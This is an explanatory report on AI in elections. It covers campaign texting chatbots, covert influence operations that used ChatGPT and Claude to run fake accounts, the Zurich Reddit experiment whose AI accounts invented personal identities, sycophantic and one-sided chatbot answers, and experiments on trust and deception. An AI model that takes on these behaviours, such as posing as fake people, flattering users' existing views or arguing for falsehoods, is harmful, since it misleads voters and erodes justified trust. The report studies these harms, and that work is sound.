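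The best-documented case is a Convos chatbot used in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election of April 2026. A group called Defend Our Courts hired Convos to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million voters whom the group had identified as undecided received texts, and over 10,000 (about 0.9%) replied.

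Taylor won easily, and neither outlet reports any measurement of the chatbot's effect. If 2 in every 100 people who talked to it switched sides, as assumed earlier, it would have gained 200 voters and changed the margin by 400 votes, too few to decide such a lopsided race.

Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos, says the Wisconsin chatbot relied only on information from Defend Our Courts. This probably reduced invented claims, but it wouldn't prevent the chatbot from misleading people with true statements, because a client that supplies all the facts can leave out the inconvenient ones. Neither outlet reports a fact-check of the conversations.

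The text introduced its sender as "a virtual assistant" and invited questions about Taylor's "record and why it matters", so recipients could tell the sender was software and could probably guess which side it supported. But in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a label like this did little to make a chatbot less persuasive unless people also read the chatbot's instructions.

Other vendor figures are harder to interpret. Santalucia said that 5% to 10% of people respond to texts, and that 10% to 20% of those go on to exchange ten or more texts. But if 5% to 10% of Vector's 2.5 million texts had drawn a reply, the firm would have received 125,000 to 250,000 replies, many more than the 20,000 to 30,000 conversations it reported. Both claims could be true if the firm texted the same people several times, or if most replies were requests to stop. Either way, about one text in a hundred led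 to a conversation, much as in Wisconsin. These figures fit researchers' suspicion that the main obstacle would be getting people to engage.

Nobody has a reliable count of the campaigns involved. Convos worked with 10 in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. By July, it had roughly half that number. Vendors told Javaid that clients prefer not to be named, partly because they don't know how the public will react. Republican campaigns seem to have adopted AI faster overall, although the Wisconsin and West Virginia deployments both helped the left. In April, a Republican operative told Axios that AI agents that phone voters to persuade them were still to come (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026).

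Early evidence from the 2026 midterms is about advertisements rather than conversations with AI. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republicans lost heavily and that James Talarico, one of the candidates whom opponents deepfaked most often, won the Senate race in Texas. These results are evidence against the idea that fake videos decide elections by themselves, but they don't show that the videos had no effect, because Talarico might have won by more without them.

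### Covert operations

Most of what is known about covert use comes from AI companies that caught people using their models for it. OpenAI's threat report of June 2025 describes an operation of Russian origin that wrote German-language posts supporting the far-right party AfD in that year's federal election. Its account on X had about 27,000 followers. Another operation, of Chinese origin, used ChatGPT to write both social media posts and replies to them, so that the posts would seem to attract discussion. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigations, said when the report came out that AI had not generally brought these operations more engagement from real people.

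Anthropic described a more automated system in *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025). A commercial operator used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X, including deciding what each account should write and when it should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. The operator promoted whatever political narratives each client wanted, which is close to a pure case of indifference to truth.

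*Generative propaganda* (2025), an independent study by Wack and colleagues, examined DCWeekly, a propaganda site with links to Russia that began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles in 2023. The site then published more than twice as many articles a day, on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

That may be because these operators were mostly not optimising for influence in the strict sense used here. They wanted to change opinions, but no reports suggest that they measured people's beliefs and fed the results back into the model. They could count posts, followers and replies, but a system tuned to those numbers might get very good at producing posts without becoming good at changing minds.

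A University of Zurich experiment on Reddit came closer to measuring persuasion. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers had AI accounts post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a forum where users award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. The researchers didn't tell the users or the moderators until the experiment was over. Some replies used information that another model had inferred about the user being answered from their posting history.

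According to the researchers' unpublished draft, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. But the human figure covers everyone who replied, including people who wrote only a quick sentence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the AI's skill. People who post on this forum also ask to hear opposing views. The result is better evidence that AI accounts can take part in a real political discussion for months without being exposed than of how persuasive they would be elsewhere.

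The accounts also invented life stories. One posed as a rape survivor and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A fact-checker checking policy claims would miss these inventions, because readers cannot check a speaker's personal experience. After the moderators objected publicly, the researchers decided not to publish the study, and the university issued a warning to the lead researcher.

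### Ordinary assistants as voting advisers

Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through a midterm ballot with ChatGPT. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Johnson describes the chatbot as "kind of a people pleaser". It had said it shouldn't try to manipulate Johnson's political views or say how to vote, but could compare candidates on criteria Johnson chose.

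Voters' use of general-purpose chatbots to learn about candidates could soon matter more than campaigns' own chatbots. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief* (2026) cites polling in which 15% of voters planned to use a chatbot for this purpose. Another 62% planned to use Google search, which now often places an AI summary above the results. Higher Ground Labs invests in campaign technology for the American left, so it has an interest in such numbers. Still, even a few per cent of voters would be far more than the roughly 1% of recipients who talk to a campaign's texting bot.

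Tests of the assistants in 2025 and 2026 produced very different error rates. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* describes the most encouraging test, run by the nonprofit States United Democracy Center. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports the least encouraging, run by Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots on news. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) covers a narrower problem.

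| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States United, 2025 | Basic election questions in six swing states | Factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's |
| States United, 2026 | The same kind of questions in three of those states | No factual errors from either |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Election questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok | At least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers |
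| NPR, August 2026 | False narratives from foreign propaganda | Chatbots debunked about three-quarters |

The gap between zero and 36% probably comes mostly from the questions. States United asked questions with settled answers, such as how to register to vote, while Forum AI's questions came from a wide-ranging test of news and current events. The tests also covered different products. A test that finds no errors may still have missed rare ones. After 300 error-free answers, for example, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%.

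Forum AI's other headline figure is that 90% of election answers failed. An answer could fail on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, so the figure includes answers with no false statements. Anchor Change, a newsletter whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, lists a clear partisan lean and a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet among the faults. These faults matter to voters, but they have different causes.

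AI systems can give voters false or outdated information without being designed to persuade them. In California's primary for governor, models that relied on their training data instead of searching the web discussed one prominent candidate's 2020 presidential campaign but lacked the information that the candidate was now running for governor. In 2024, Matt Lusty, a political consultant in Utah, asked ChatGPT how a "MAGA Republican" should vote. According to Deseret News, it recommended a candidate based on an endorsement by Donald Trump that didn't exist. Such a false claim would be very useful to a campaign, but nothing suggests that anyone wanted ChatGPT to help that candidate.

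Omissions can mislead as much as errors. In the 2026 States United test, ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of the candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time. But the practitioners who monitored the California race found that leading models listed the whole field well. Web search might explain the difference, since States United tested the free version of ChatGPT, but nobody has compared the two sets of answers. A list that leaves out minor candidates favours the major ones, even if everything in it is true and nobody intended the bias.

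**Agreement with the user** is a separate problem. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might pick out material that reinforces the way someone already leans, leaving them "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". Earlier experiments found that training for user approval can produce this tendency. It doesn't necessarily help either candidate overall, because it pushes supporters of each side further in the direction they already lean.

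It is still unclear how often this happens in real election conversations. Adam Berinsky and two colleagues at MIT have been collecting chatbots' answers to voters' questions. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the researchers thought it was too early to conclude anything definite about systematic bias or accuracy, but already advised voters not to treat AI as a neutral source.

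**One-sided framing** can result from uneven source material. When Johnson asked about immigration, ChatGPT gave plenty of information about Senator Shelley Moore Capito's record but little about the challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson. It said it had avoided assigning Anderson generic Democratic positions without evidence. That was honest, but Johnson still learned more about one candidate than the other. In California, models constantly cited the state's official page of candidate statements, but only one of the four candidates for governor that the monitors tracked had submitted a statement.

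Campaigns now structure their websites and profiles so that chatbots will use them, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. Higher Ground Labs advises campaigns to fill authoritative sources with accurate, substantive content, and recommends firms that help. An assistant that isn't optimised for political influence can therefore still pass on material that someone else wrote to win votes. Foreign propagandists can try the same technique, although the assistants in NPR's test challenged most of the false narratives put to them.

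An investigator could tell these problems apart by asking the same question twice, posing as a supporter of each side in turn. A sycophantic assistant will change its answer to suit the person asking. A campaign's system should favour its own candidate whoever asks, though it may change its arguments. Gaps in the source material would tilt both answers toward the better-documented candidate, so they are easier than sycophancy to confuse with deliberate persuasion. To tell those two apart, the investigator would also have to check the sources.

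The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. A recommendation can influence a voter, but if the voter asked for it and supplied the criteria, it doesn't show that the system was optimised for a particular result.

### Persuasive techniques in everyday answers

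Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, found persuasive techniques in 7,654 of the 7,657 everyday chatbot replies they analysed. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The conversations began with questions from four Reddit forums, one of them about politics. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, to check the replies, including its own, for 40 techniques.

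The most common technique was the "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9% of replies, so an assistant that explains its answer counts as persuading. The researchers point out that a message can contain a technique without being persuasive. A model played every user, so the study could not test whether the replies changed people's minds. Of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same questions, 63.4% contained at least one technique. Length may account for some of the gap between the comments and the AI replies, because a longer text has more room for techniques.

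It is more useful to compare the same models with and without an instruction to persuade. With the instruction, framing (presenting a matter so as to favour one view of it) rose by 18.4 percentage points, from about a third of replies to about half. Prompts for the user to reflect fell from about 21% to 3.7%, while logical appeals rose by only about 8 points. The presence of arguments is therefore a weak sign that a system is trying to persuade, and a lack of encouragement to think the matter over may be a stronger one.

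These are averages from simulated conversations, and the models date from 2025. The labelling was also less certain for rarer techniques, where the two human annotators who checked a sample agreed less often. But the comparison suggests a practical way to audit a deployed chatbot, by measuring how much its replies differ from those of the same model without the operator's instructions.

### Why effects on votes stay hidden

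None of these cases has a credible estimate of votes gained or lost. For campaign chatbots, one reason is that only the voter and the operator have the text conversation, whereas anyone can see a television advertisement. Vendors also keep their clients' names confidential.

People who receive the messages also differ from people who don't. Defend Our Courts chose voters it had identified as undecided, and those who replied were presumably more interested in the race than those who didn't. For example, if 60% of the people who replied voted for Taylor, compared with 55% of those who ignored the text, the chatbot might have caused the difference, or people who already liked Taylor might have been more likely to reply.

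Randomly withholding the texts from some voters would solve that problem but run into another. If 0.9% of recipients reply and 2% of those switch, texting raises the candidate's share of the vote among all recipients by

0.009 × 0.02 = 0.00018

or 0.018 percentage points. To detect that reliably by comparing the texted and untexted groups, researchers would need about 120 million people in each. Wisconsin has about 6 million inhabitants.

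A much better experiment would randomise people after they reply, sending half to the chatbot and half to, say, a web page about the candidate. With 5,000 people in each half, it could detect a difference of about 3 percentage points but would miss one of 2 points. Ballots are secret, so the researchers would have to ask people how they voted and hope that most answered. Turnout is easier to study because American states record who voted.

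So far, most success stories come from people with something to sell. Carroll calls the Convos chatbot "the greatest volunteer you've ever had", and Deseret News says it helped Taylor win, though the race wasn't close. Covert operators also have reason to report success. OpenAI found that the Chinese operation that replied to its own posts had also used ChatGPT to write internal performance reviews.

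Reports by AI companies may instead understate the influence of these operations. They cover only operations that a company detected on its own service and chose to report, so they omit any that were never caught or that ran an open model on their own computers. The low engagement they describe is good evidence about clumsy operations but weaker evidence about skilful ones.

### Which rules reach the goal and which reach only the falsehood

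Most American rules on AI in elections concern what voters see or hear. By spring 2026, 29 states had banned political deepfakes or required campaigns to disclose AI-generated material, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). Deseret News points out that these laws don't affect how a chatbot describes a candidate. The Express Tribune (2026) calls the laws largely untested and notes that no federal regulation restricts AI in political messaging, though the Federal Communications Commission did rule against AI-generated voices in robocalls after a 2024 call imitated Joe Biden.

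Deepfake laws only loosely fit the problem of false information, as two advertisements against Talarico show. PolitiFact reports that in one, a lifelike fake Talarico calls Jesus a "radical feminist" in a scene that never happened. In the other, from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the fake Talarico reads out social media posts that the real Talarico wrote. A deepfake law can apply to both advertisements, even though the words in the second were genuine, but it wouldn't apply to a chatbot that texted voters an invented quotation.

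North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose in the first message if the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant, and New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule in July 2026. In the tax example, the rival's chatbot could comply with such a rule and still cite the $11,000 figure.

European law goes further in regulating what a system is designed to do. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour, so a regulator needn't prove intent. But for the ban to apply, the technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It isn't obvious that one changed vote would count as significant harm.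 The Act separately classes AI intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, whether or not the AI's claims are true, but the duties for that category don't apply yet.

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Whether it covers a message depends on who is behind the message and why. Political advertisements must carry a label and identify their sponsor, and advertisers need a person's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them online. A chatbot that a campaign pays a vendor to run would probably count as advertising. These disclosures would give voters a reason to be wary, but the regulation doesn't require the chatbot's claims to be accurate, so voters would have to check them themselves.

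| Rule or policy | What triggers it | Effect on a campaign chatbot that misleads with true facts |
|---|---|---|
| US state deepfake laws | Fake images, video or voices | None |
| North Dakota and California texting rules | Use of a virtual assistant | It must identify itself |
| EU AI Act ban | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Possible ban, if a regulator can show the harm |
| EU political advertising regulation | Political advertising | It must name its sponsor |
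| OpenAI's usage policies | Political campaigning | Banned from OpenAI's models |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | A model's capacity for manipulation at severe scale | None directly |

AI developers' policies differ in a similar way. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid political campaigning whether or not it is honest. Anthropic broadly banned campaign content until 2025, when it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. The narrower policy can allow an honest campaign chatbot, but the company then has to judge which ones are honest. Neither policy applies to a campaign that runs an open model on its own computers.

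Developers also decide which dangerous abilities to test for before they release a model. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for such tests, and said it would address the problem through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The threshold covers the ability to influence people rather than the truth of individual statements, but it is so high that a chatbot that swung a close race for a state court could fall well below it.

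## Effects on public trust

A campaign chatbot that wins no votes can still do harm if it changes which sources people believe. Voters can trust or distrust AI systems, the news and other information they come across, and the way officials run elections and count votes. Trust in each can change independently. For example, someone may follow a chatbot's advice on a ballot measure while doubting both the newspapers and the vote count.

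*Misplaced trust* means believing a source more than it deserves, as when a voter accepts the rival campaign's invented $2,400 tax bill. *Lost trust* means believing a source less than it deserves, as when a voter reads the correct figure of $300 in a newspaper and dismisses it as probably fake. Making people warier of everything reduces misplaced trust but increases lost trust.

### How indifferent sources make honest ones less believable

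Suppose an honest source asserts a claim 95% of the time if it is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A truth-indifferent source always asserts it, because the claim suits its goal. A reader starts out thinking the claim as likely to be true as false, knows that a share q of sources is indifferent, and can't tell which ones. By Bayes' rule, once a source asserts the claim, the reader should believe it with probability

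(0.95 + 0.05q) / (1 + q)

Suppose that 70 of 100 sources are honest and 30 are indifferent to the truth. If the claim is true, an average of 66.5 honest sources and all 30 indifferent ones assert it, for a total of 96.5. If it is false, an average of 3.5 honest sources assert it by mistake, along with the same 30, for a total of 33.5. Belief in the claim should therefore be 96.5 / (96.5 + 33.5), or 74%.

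| Share of indifferent sources | Belief after one source asserts the claim | Belief after two independent sources do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 87% | 98% |
| 30% | 74% | 89% |
| 50% | 65% | 78% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Honest sources are still right 95% of the time when they assert something, but when 30% of sources are indifferent (q = 0.3), a rational reader gives their assertions only a 74% chance of being true. The reader gives the indifferent sources' assertions the same 74%, although those carry no information. The first few indifferent sources reduce trust the most. Raising their share from zero to 10% lowers the reader's belief in an assertion by 8 percentage points, while raising it from 40% to 50% lowers that belief by about 4.

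A second source restores much of the lost trust, but only if it is independent of the first. One operator with a hundred fake accounts can make a claim look widely confirmed, so exposing covert campaigns may also make people doubt genuine agreement.

The model assumes that readers can't tell sources apart. If readers know a newspaper is honest, it keeps its 95% no matter how many indifferent sources there are. The model also assumes that an indifferent source would have a reason to make the claim, so it applies much better to claims about a rival's tax plan than to claims about a football score.

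There is evidence that readers discount claims both too little and too much when some sources are indifferent to accuracy. If 30% of sources are indifferent and a reader is still 95% confident in every claim, their confidence is 21 percentage points too high. If only 10% are indifferent but the reader assumes half are, they are 65% confident in true reports when they should be 87% confident.

### Relying on an adviser that is always wrong

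*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people stop following an AI adviser that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, such as whether a billiard ball is rougher than an exact model of the Earth of the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model. Its prompt told it to argue for an assigned answer as effectively as possible and allowed it to make false claims.

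In the first four conversations, some participants had an adviser that always argued for the right answer and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows how many switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

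| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | One they had right and were sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | One they had right and were sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference, and even the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Participants weren't necessarily being irrational. The researchers had every adviser agree with the participant twice and disagree twice in the first four conversations, and they picked questions on which the participant was confidently right half the time and confidently wrong the other half. Participants therefore couldn't identify the honest adviser by whether it agreed with them, and could judge only by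 the quality of the arguments, which apparently wasn't enough.

With feedback, people adjusted, but too little when they were unsure. An honest source that is wrong 5% of the time would make four errors in a row about once in 160,000 attempts, so four exposed errors should be enough to show that an adviser is not such a source. Yet 61% of people in the first experiment switched to the answer of an adviser that had just been wrong four times. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

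Political claims rarely come with feedback this quick or clear. Nobody finds out what a tax plan costs a typical household until it becomes law, and then people argue about which effects it caused. Voters' circumstances probably resemble the second experiment more than the first.

Without feedback, participants in the second experiment guessed that the always-right adviser had made fewer errors than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a 7-point scale), but they followed both equally often. Even people who had received feedback couldn't tell whether the bad adviser was mistaken or deliberately misleading, rating "made errors" at 5.7 out of 7 and "intentionally instructed to argue for an incorrect answer" at 5.9. So a voter who discovers that the $2,400 figure is false may well attribute it to an ordinary hallucination and keep using the chatbot.

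### When the truth had an advantage

Jones and colleagues tested whether true answers were easier to argue for by pooling 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its earlier record couldn't distort the comparison. The AI persuaded participants 81% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong.

That gap was larger for people who were more confident in their original answer. The estimated advantage of arguing for the truth was about 1 percentage point for someone 50% confident and about 17 points for someone 90% confident, because confident people were harder to talk out of a right answer (60%) than a wrong one (77%). The advantage disappeared when the AI gave only a one-line hint with no argument, so it seems to come from people testing the reasoning against what they know.

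This may explain why the conspiracy experiments found no general advantage for truth when the models could lie, since the researchers had recruited people who were unsure. It also suggests that a dishonest campaign would most easily mislead voters who have never thought about the issue. Unlike voters who have read the tax plan, for example, they have nothing to check the $2,400 against.

A fourth experiment compared AI with human advisers, without telling participants which they had. The AI persuaded people in 83% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 65%. A perfect record made the AI more persuasive: in the last conversation it persuaded 90% of people, compared with 55% for an AI that had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust in the AI started high, at 83% in the first disagreement, and fell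 when people received feedback on its errors.

The first three experiments used American students, participants earned nothing for correct answers, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. The models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, are no longer current. People with strong political loyalties would presumably be harder to persuade about politics than about billiard balls. People can also discount a persuader once they know its purpose, as participants did when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr let them read the chatbot's instructions.

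### More trust after a misleading conversation

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people's trust in generative AI rose even after a chatbot had misled them. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust rose by 0.52 points among people whose chatbot had promoted a conspiracy theory and by 0.37 among those whose chatbot had debunked one. The researchers measured trust before telling anyone about the deception.

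The difference of 0.15 points is small. The researchers hadn't specified the comparison in advance, and the difference was only marginal in their second experiment. The firmer finding is that misleading people didn't reduce their trust in the AI, and a pleasant conversation of either kind may raise it.

Participants' ratings of the chatbots offer some hints about why. They found the promoting chatbot more collaborative than the debunking one and its arguments stronger. They also said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 on a 10-point scale). They rated the two as about equally unbiased. Everyone had chosen a theory they found partly believable, so the debunker had to contradict them, while the promoter could agree with them. Invented evidence also has an unfair advantage in novelty, because nobody can have heard it before.

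### The liar's dividend

Politicians can benefit directly from distrust. Once voters know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on tape can claim the tape is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of dismissing true evidence this way the *liar's dividend*. In the model above, the politician is trying to raise the reader's estimate of q. A reader whose estimate rises from 10% to 30% should lower their belief in the story from 87% to 74%, even though nothing about the story or its source has changed.

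*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested how people respond when politicians dismiss true stories as false, in five experiments with 15,287 Americans. Participants read or watched a real story about a former politician's offensive or embarrassing remarks, followed by a randomly assigned response from the politician. The politician either stayed silent or called the story false and misleading. In denying it, the politician either stressed that nobody can know what is true these days or blamed political opponents.

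Among people who read the story as text, the "nobody can know" response raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people opposed to the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 among supporters of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among supporters of the other party.

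It is less certain whether people stopped believing the story. Three experiments found no clear change, but their question was ambiguous. In the last experiment, researchers asked whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 36%. Some people may simply have liked a politician who fought back.

Video was much harder to dismiss. Only one of four tests with video produced a gain, when politicians blamed opponents just after the 2022 elections. The wording may explain part of the difference from text, because the politician alleged a deepfake in the video version but only denied the story in the text version. More importantly, all the experiments date from 2021 and 2022, when participants had seen far fewer convincing AI videos than people have now, so video may no longer offer the same protection.

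AI may also be less to blame than the name suggests. In another of the experiments, an allegation of misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did. But it raised support by only 0.06 standard deviations more than a plain denial, a difference that could be due to chance, and politicians were issuing denials long before AI-generated video existed.

Schiff and colleagues also expected these false claims to erode trust in the media, but trust was no lower than when the politician stayed silent. It was 0.12 standard deviations lower than when the politician apologised, but an apology confirms that the reporters were right, so the difference may have come from the apology raising trust rather than the false claim lowering it. Repeated claims over years might have a larger effect than one claim in a survey. In the one experiment that included a fact-check, it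 eliminated the politician's gain, which was already small.

### Warnings that lower belief in true news

Warning people about AI fakes can have the same side effect as a politician's false alarm. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation. Others saw a similar video about AI art, or no video. Everyone then judged eight news items, each a headline with a picture. Four reported real events, and the researchers had made the other four with AI.

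The disinformation video raised the odds of calling an item fake by 16%. If people would otherwise have called half the items fake, they would call about 54% fake after watching it. The effect was no weaker for genuine items than for fake ones.

To separate suspicion from skill, the researchers used a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score is based on the share of genuine items a person accepts and the share of fakes they accept. Each share is converted into a position on a bell curve, and the position for fakes is subtracted from the position for genuine items. Someone who can't tell the two apart accepts equal shares of both and scores 0. The average score was 0.15, about what a person would get by accepting 49% of genuine items and 43% of fakes. The video didn't improve the average.

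The evidence for the extra suspicion is moderate. A separate test for a difference in bias between the groups was inconclusive, and the main analysis seems to have treated each person's eight answers as if they came from eight people, which tends to exaggerate certainty. The video gave no advice on how to spot a fake. Tulin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which warnings reduced belief in both true and false news, but helped people tell them apart because belief in false news fell further.

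Warnings about false news can do harm by making readers doubt all news, because most news is accurate. Suppose 95 of every 100 items a reader sees are true, and a warning makes the reader reject an extra 4% of both true and false items. For every 100 items, the reader then rejects 3.8 more true ones and 0.2 more false ones, or 19 extra true items for each extra false one.

However, suspicion need not drive people away from good sources. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, where one of the researchers works. In early 2025, 17,199 people, nearly all subscribers, took one of two quizzes. One asked them to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, and only 28% of answers were right. The other asked where real pictures had been taken, and most people found it easy.

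The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered trust in news outlets and social media platforms by about 0.05 (0.1 according to an abstract of the working paper by Campante and colleagues). Trust in the *Süddeutsche* itself also fell, by about 0.02 points from an average of 2.9 on a scale with a maximum of 3. But people who had taken the AI quiz visited the paper's site 2.5% more often than the others over the next three days, and were about a third less likely to cancel their subscriptions over five months.

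Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes every outlet harder to rely on, but trustworthy outlets can limit the damage. People trust those outlets a little less than before but need them more, because the alternatives have got worse faster. The table of discounted belief gives the same result. When 30% of unknown sources are indifferent to accuracy, moving from an unknown source to one known to be honest raises justified belief from 74% to 95%. When half are indifferent, the gain is 30 points.

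This is encouraging for newspapers with loyal readers, but less so for little-known local papers and for voters who don't already trust a source. In a follow-up sample in February 2026, people who had taken the AI quiz were no more concerned about misinformation than the others.

### AI-written warnings about election rumours

More specific warnings, including ones written by AI, can lower belief in falsehoods and raise trust at the same time. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, July 2026) reports a trial of *prebunking*, which means refuting a false claim before people meet it in full. The trial was led from the California Institute of Technology and ran in the last days before the 2024 presidential election, with 5,432 registered American voters.

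OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the refutations, using instructions that researchers had refined by reviewing its drafts. About one participant in nine was assigned to read an article, and the rest to talk to a chatbot that followed a script and drew on the same material. The rumours were either that non-citizens were voting in large numbers or that electoral rolls were full of dead and impossibly old people. A control group got AI-written material on other subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read published articles that made the false claims.

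| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Effect straight away | Effect after the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours refuted | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in the other set of rumours | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (may be chance) |

After people read the articles, belief in the assigned rumours rose by about 0.19 points in the control group but fell by about 0.13 among those who had received the refutations. Confidence in the count rose most among Republicans (by 0.25), who had started with the least. Confidence in the count of people's own ballots or their county's didn't clearly rise, which makes sense, since the rumours were about fraud on a larger scale.

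These effects are small, and the chatbot did not clearly outperform the cheaper article, although the article group was too small to rule out a modest difference. The chatbot differed from a campaign's persuasion system mainly in its goal and its material. It still aimed to change beliefs, but the researchers based its arguments on checked facts and guidance from the federal agency responsible for election security. The trial shows that a system designed to influence people can also be accurate if someone gives it accurate material.

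The reported outcomes don't include belief in true reports of election problems. The large effect on rumours that the refutations never mentioned could mean that people had learned to recognise a type of false claim, or that they had become less willing to believe any claim about faulty rolls or illegal votes, including a correct one. The Canadian experiment shows why a test needs both true and false items.

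Greater trust in an election is also an improvement only if the election deserves it. Linegar and colleagues note that there is little systematic evidence of significant fraud in modern American elections, so their refutations made people's beliefs more accurate. A government could use the same method to reassure voters about a rigged count, and a system optimised only to raise voters' confidence would do so whether or not the count was honest.

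### What surveys can't separate

The Caltech trial also shows how hard it is to measure AI's influence with surveys. Before the refutations, Democrats rated their confidence in the national count at 8.4 out of 10, independents at 6.8 and Republicans at 5.8. After Donald Trump won, Republicans' confidence relative to other voters rose by roughly a full point in the researchers' statistical model, about six times the immediate effect of the refutations. Supporters of the winning side become more confident that the election was fair, which political scientists call the *winner effect*.

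Suppose AI lowered every voter's confidence in elections by 0.1 points, while the result raised confidence by 1 point among the 40% of voters on the winning side and had no effect on the rest. Average confidence would rise by 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.3 points, so a poll would show growing trust in elections and no sign of the damage. If the other side had won, the same poll might have made AI look far more harmful than it was.

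Low trust in the media also predates chatbots. In four of the liar's dividend experiments, run in 2021 and 2022, only 23% to 33% of people in the control groups said they trusted the media. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, cited by Schiff and colleagues, 89% of Americans said they came across made-up news at least sometimes. A 2026 survey that finds widespread worry and distrust may be measuring attitudes people already held.

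Reading dozens of articles about deepfakes may also make people distrust the news, even if no AI system has ever misled them. The Canadian participants became more suspicious after hearing about AI for two minutes, before they had judged any fakes. A survey could try to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of AI content by asking people how much of it they have seen, but they would have to recognise it, and the newspaper's readers mostly couldn't.

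Average trust in "the news" can also hide large differences between sources. In the 2025 German experiment, people in the comparison group rated their trust in the public broadcasters at 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 3, the tabloid *Bild* at 0.8 and X at about 0.25. These people were mostly subscribers to one serious newspaper, so the ratings don't represent Germany as a whole, but a general question about trust would have combined them into a single answer.

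People's behaviour may not match the trust they report. Participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues rated the always-wrong adviser at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them followed it. The German readers said they trusted their newspaper slightly less, but then read it more. A survey would have missed the first group's misplaced trust and overstated how much trust the second group had lost.
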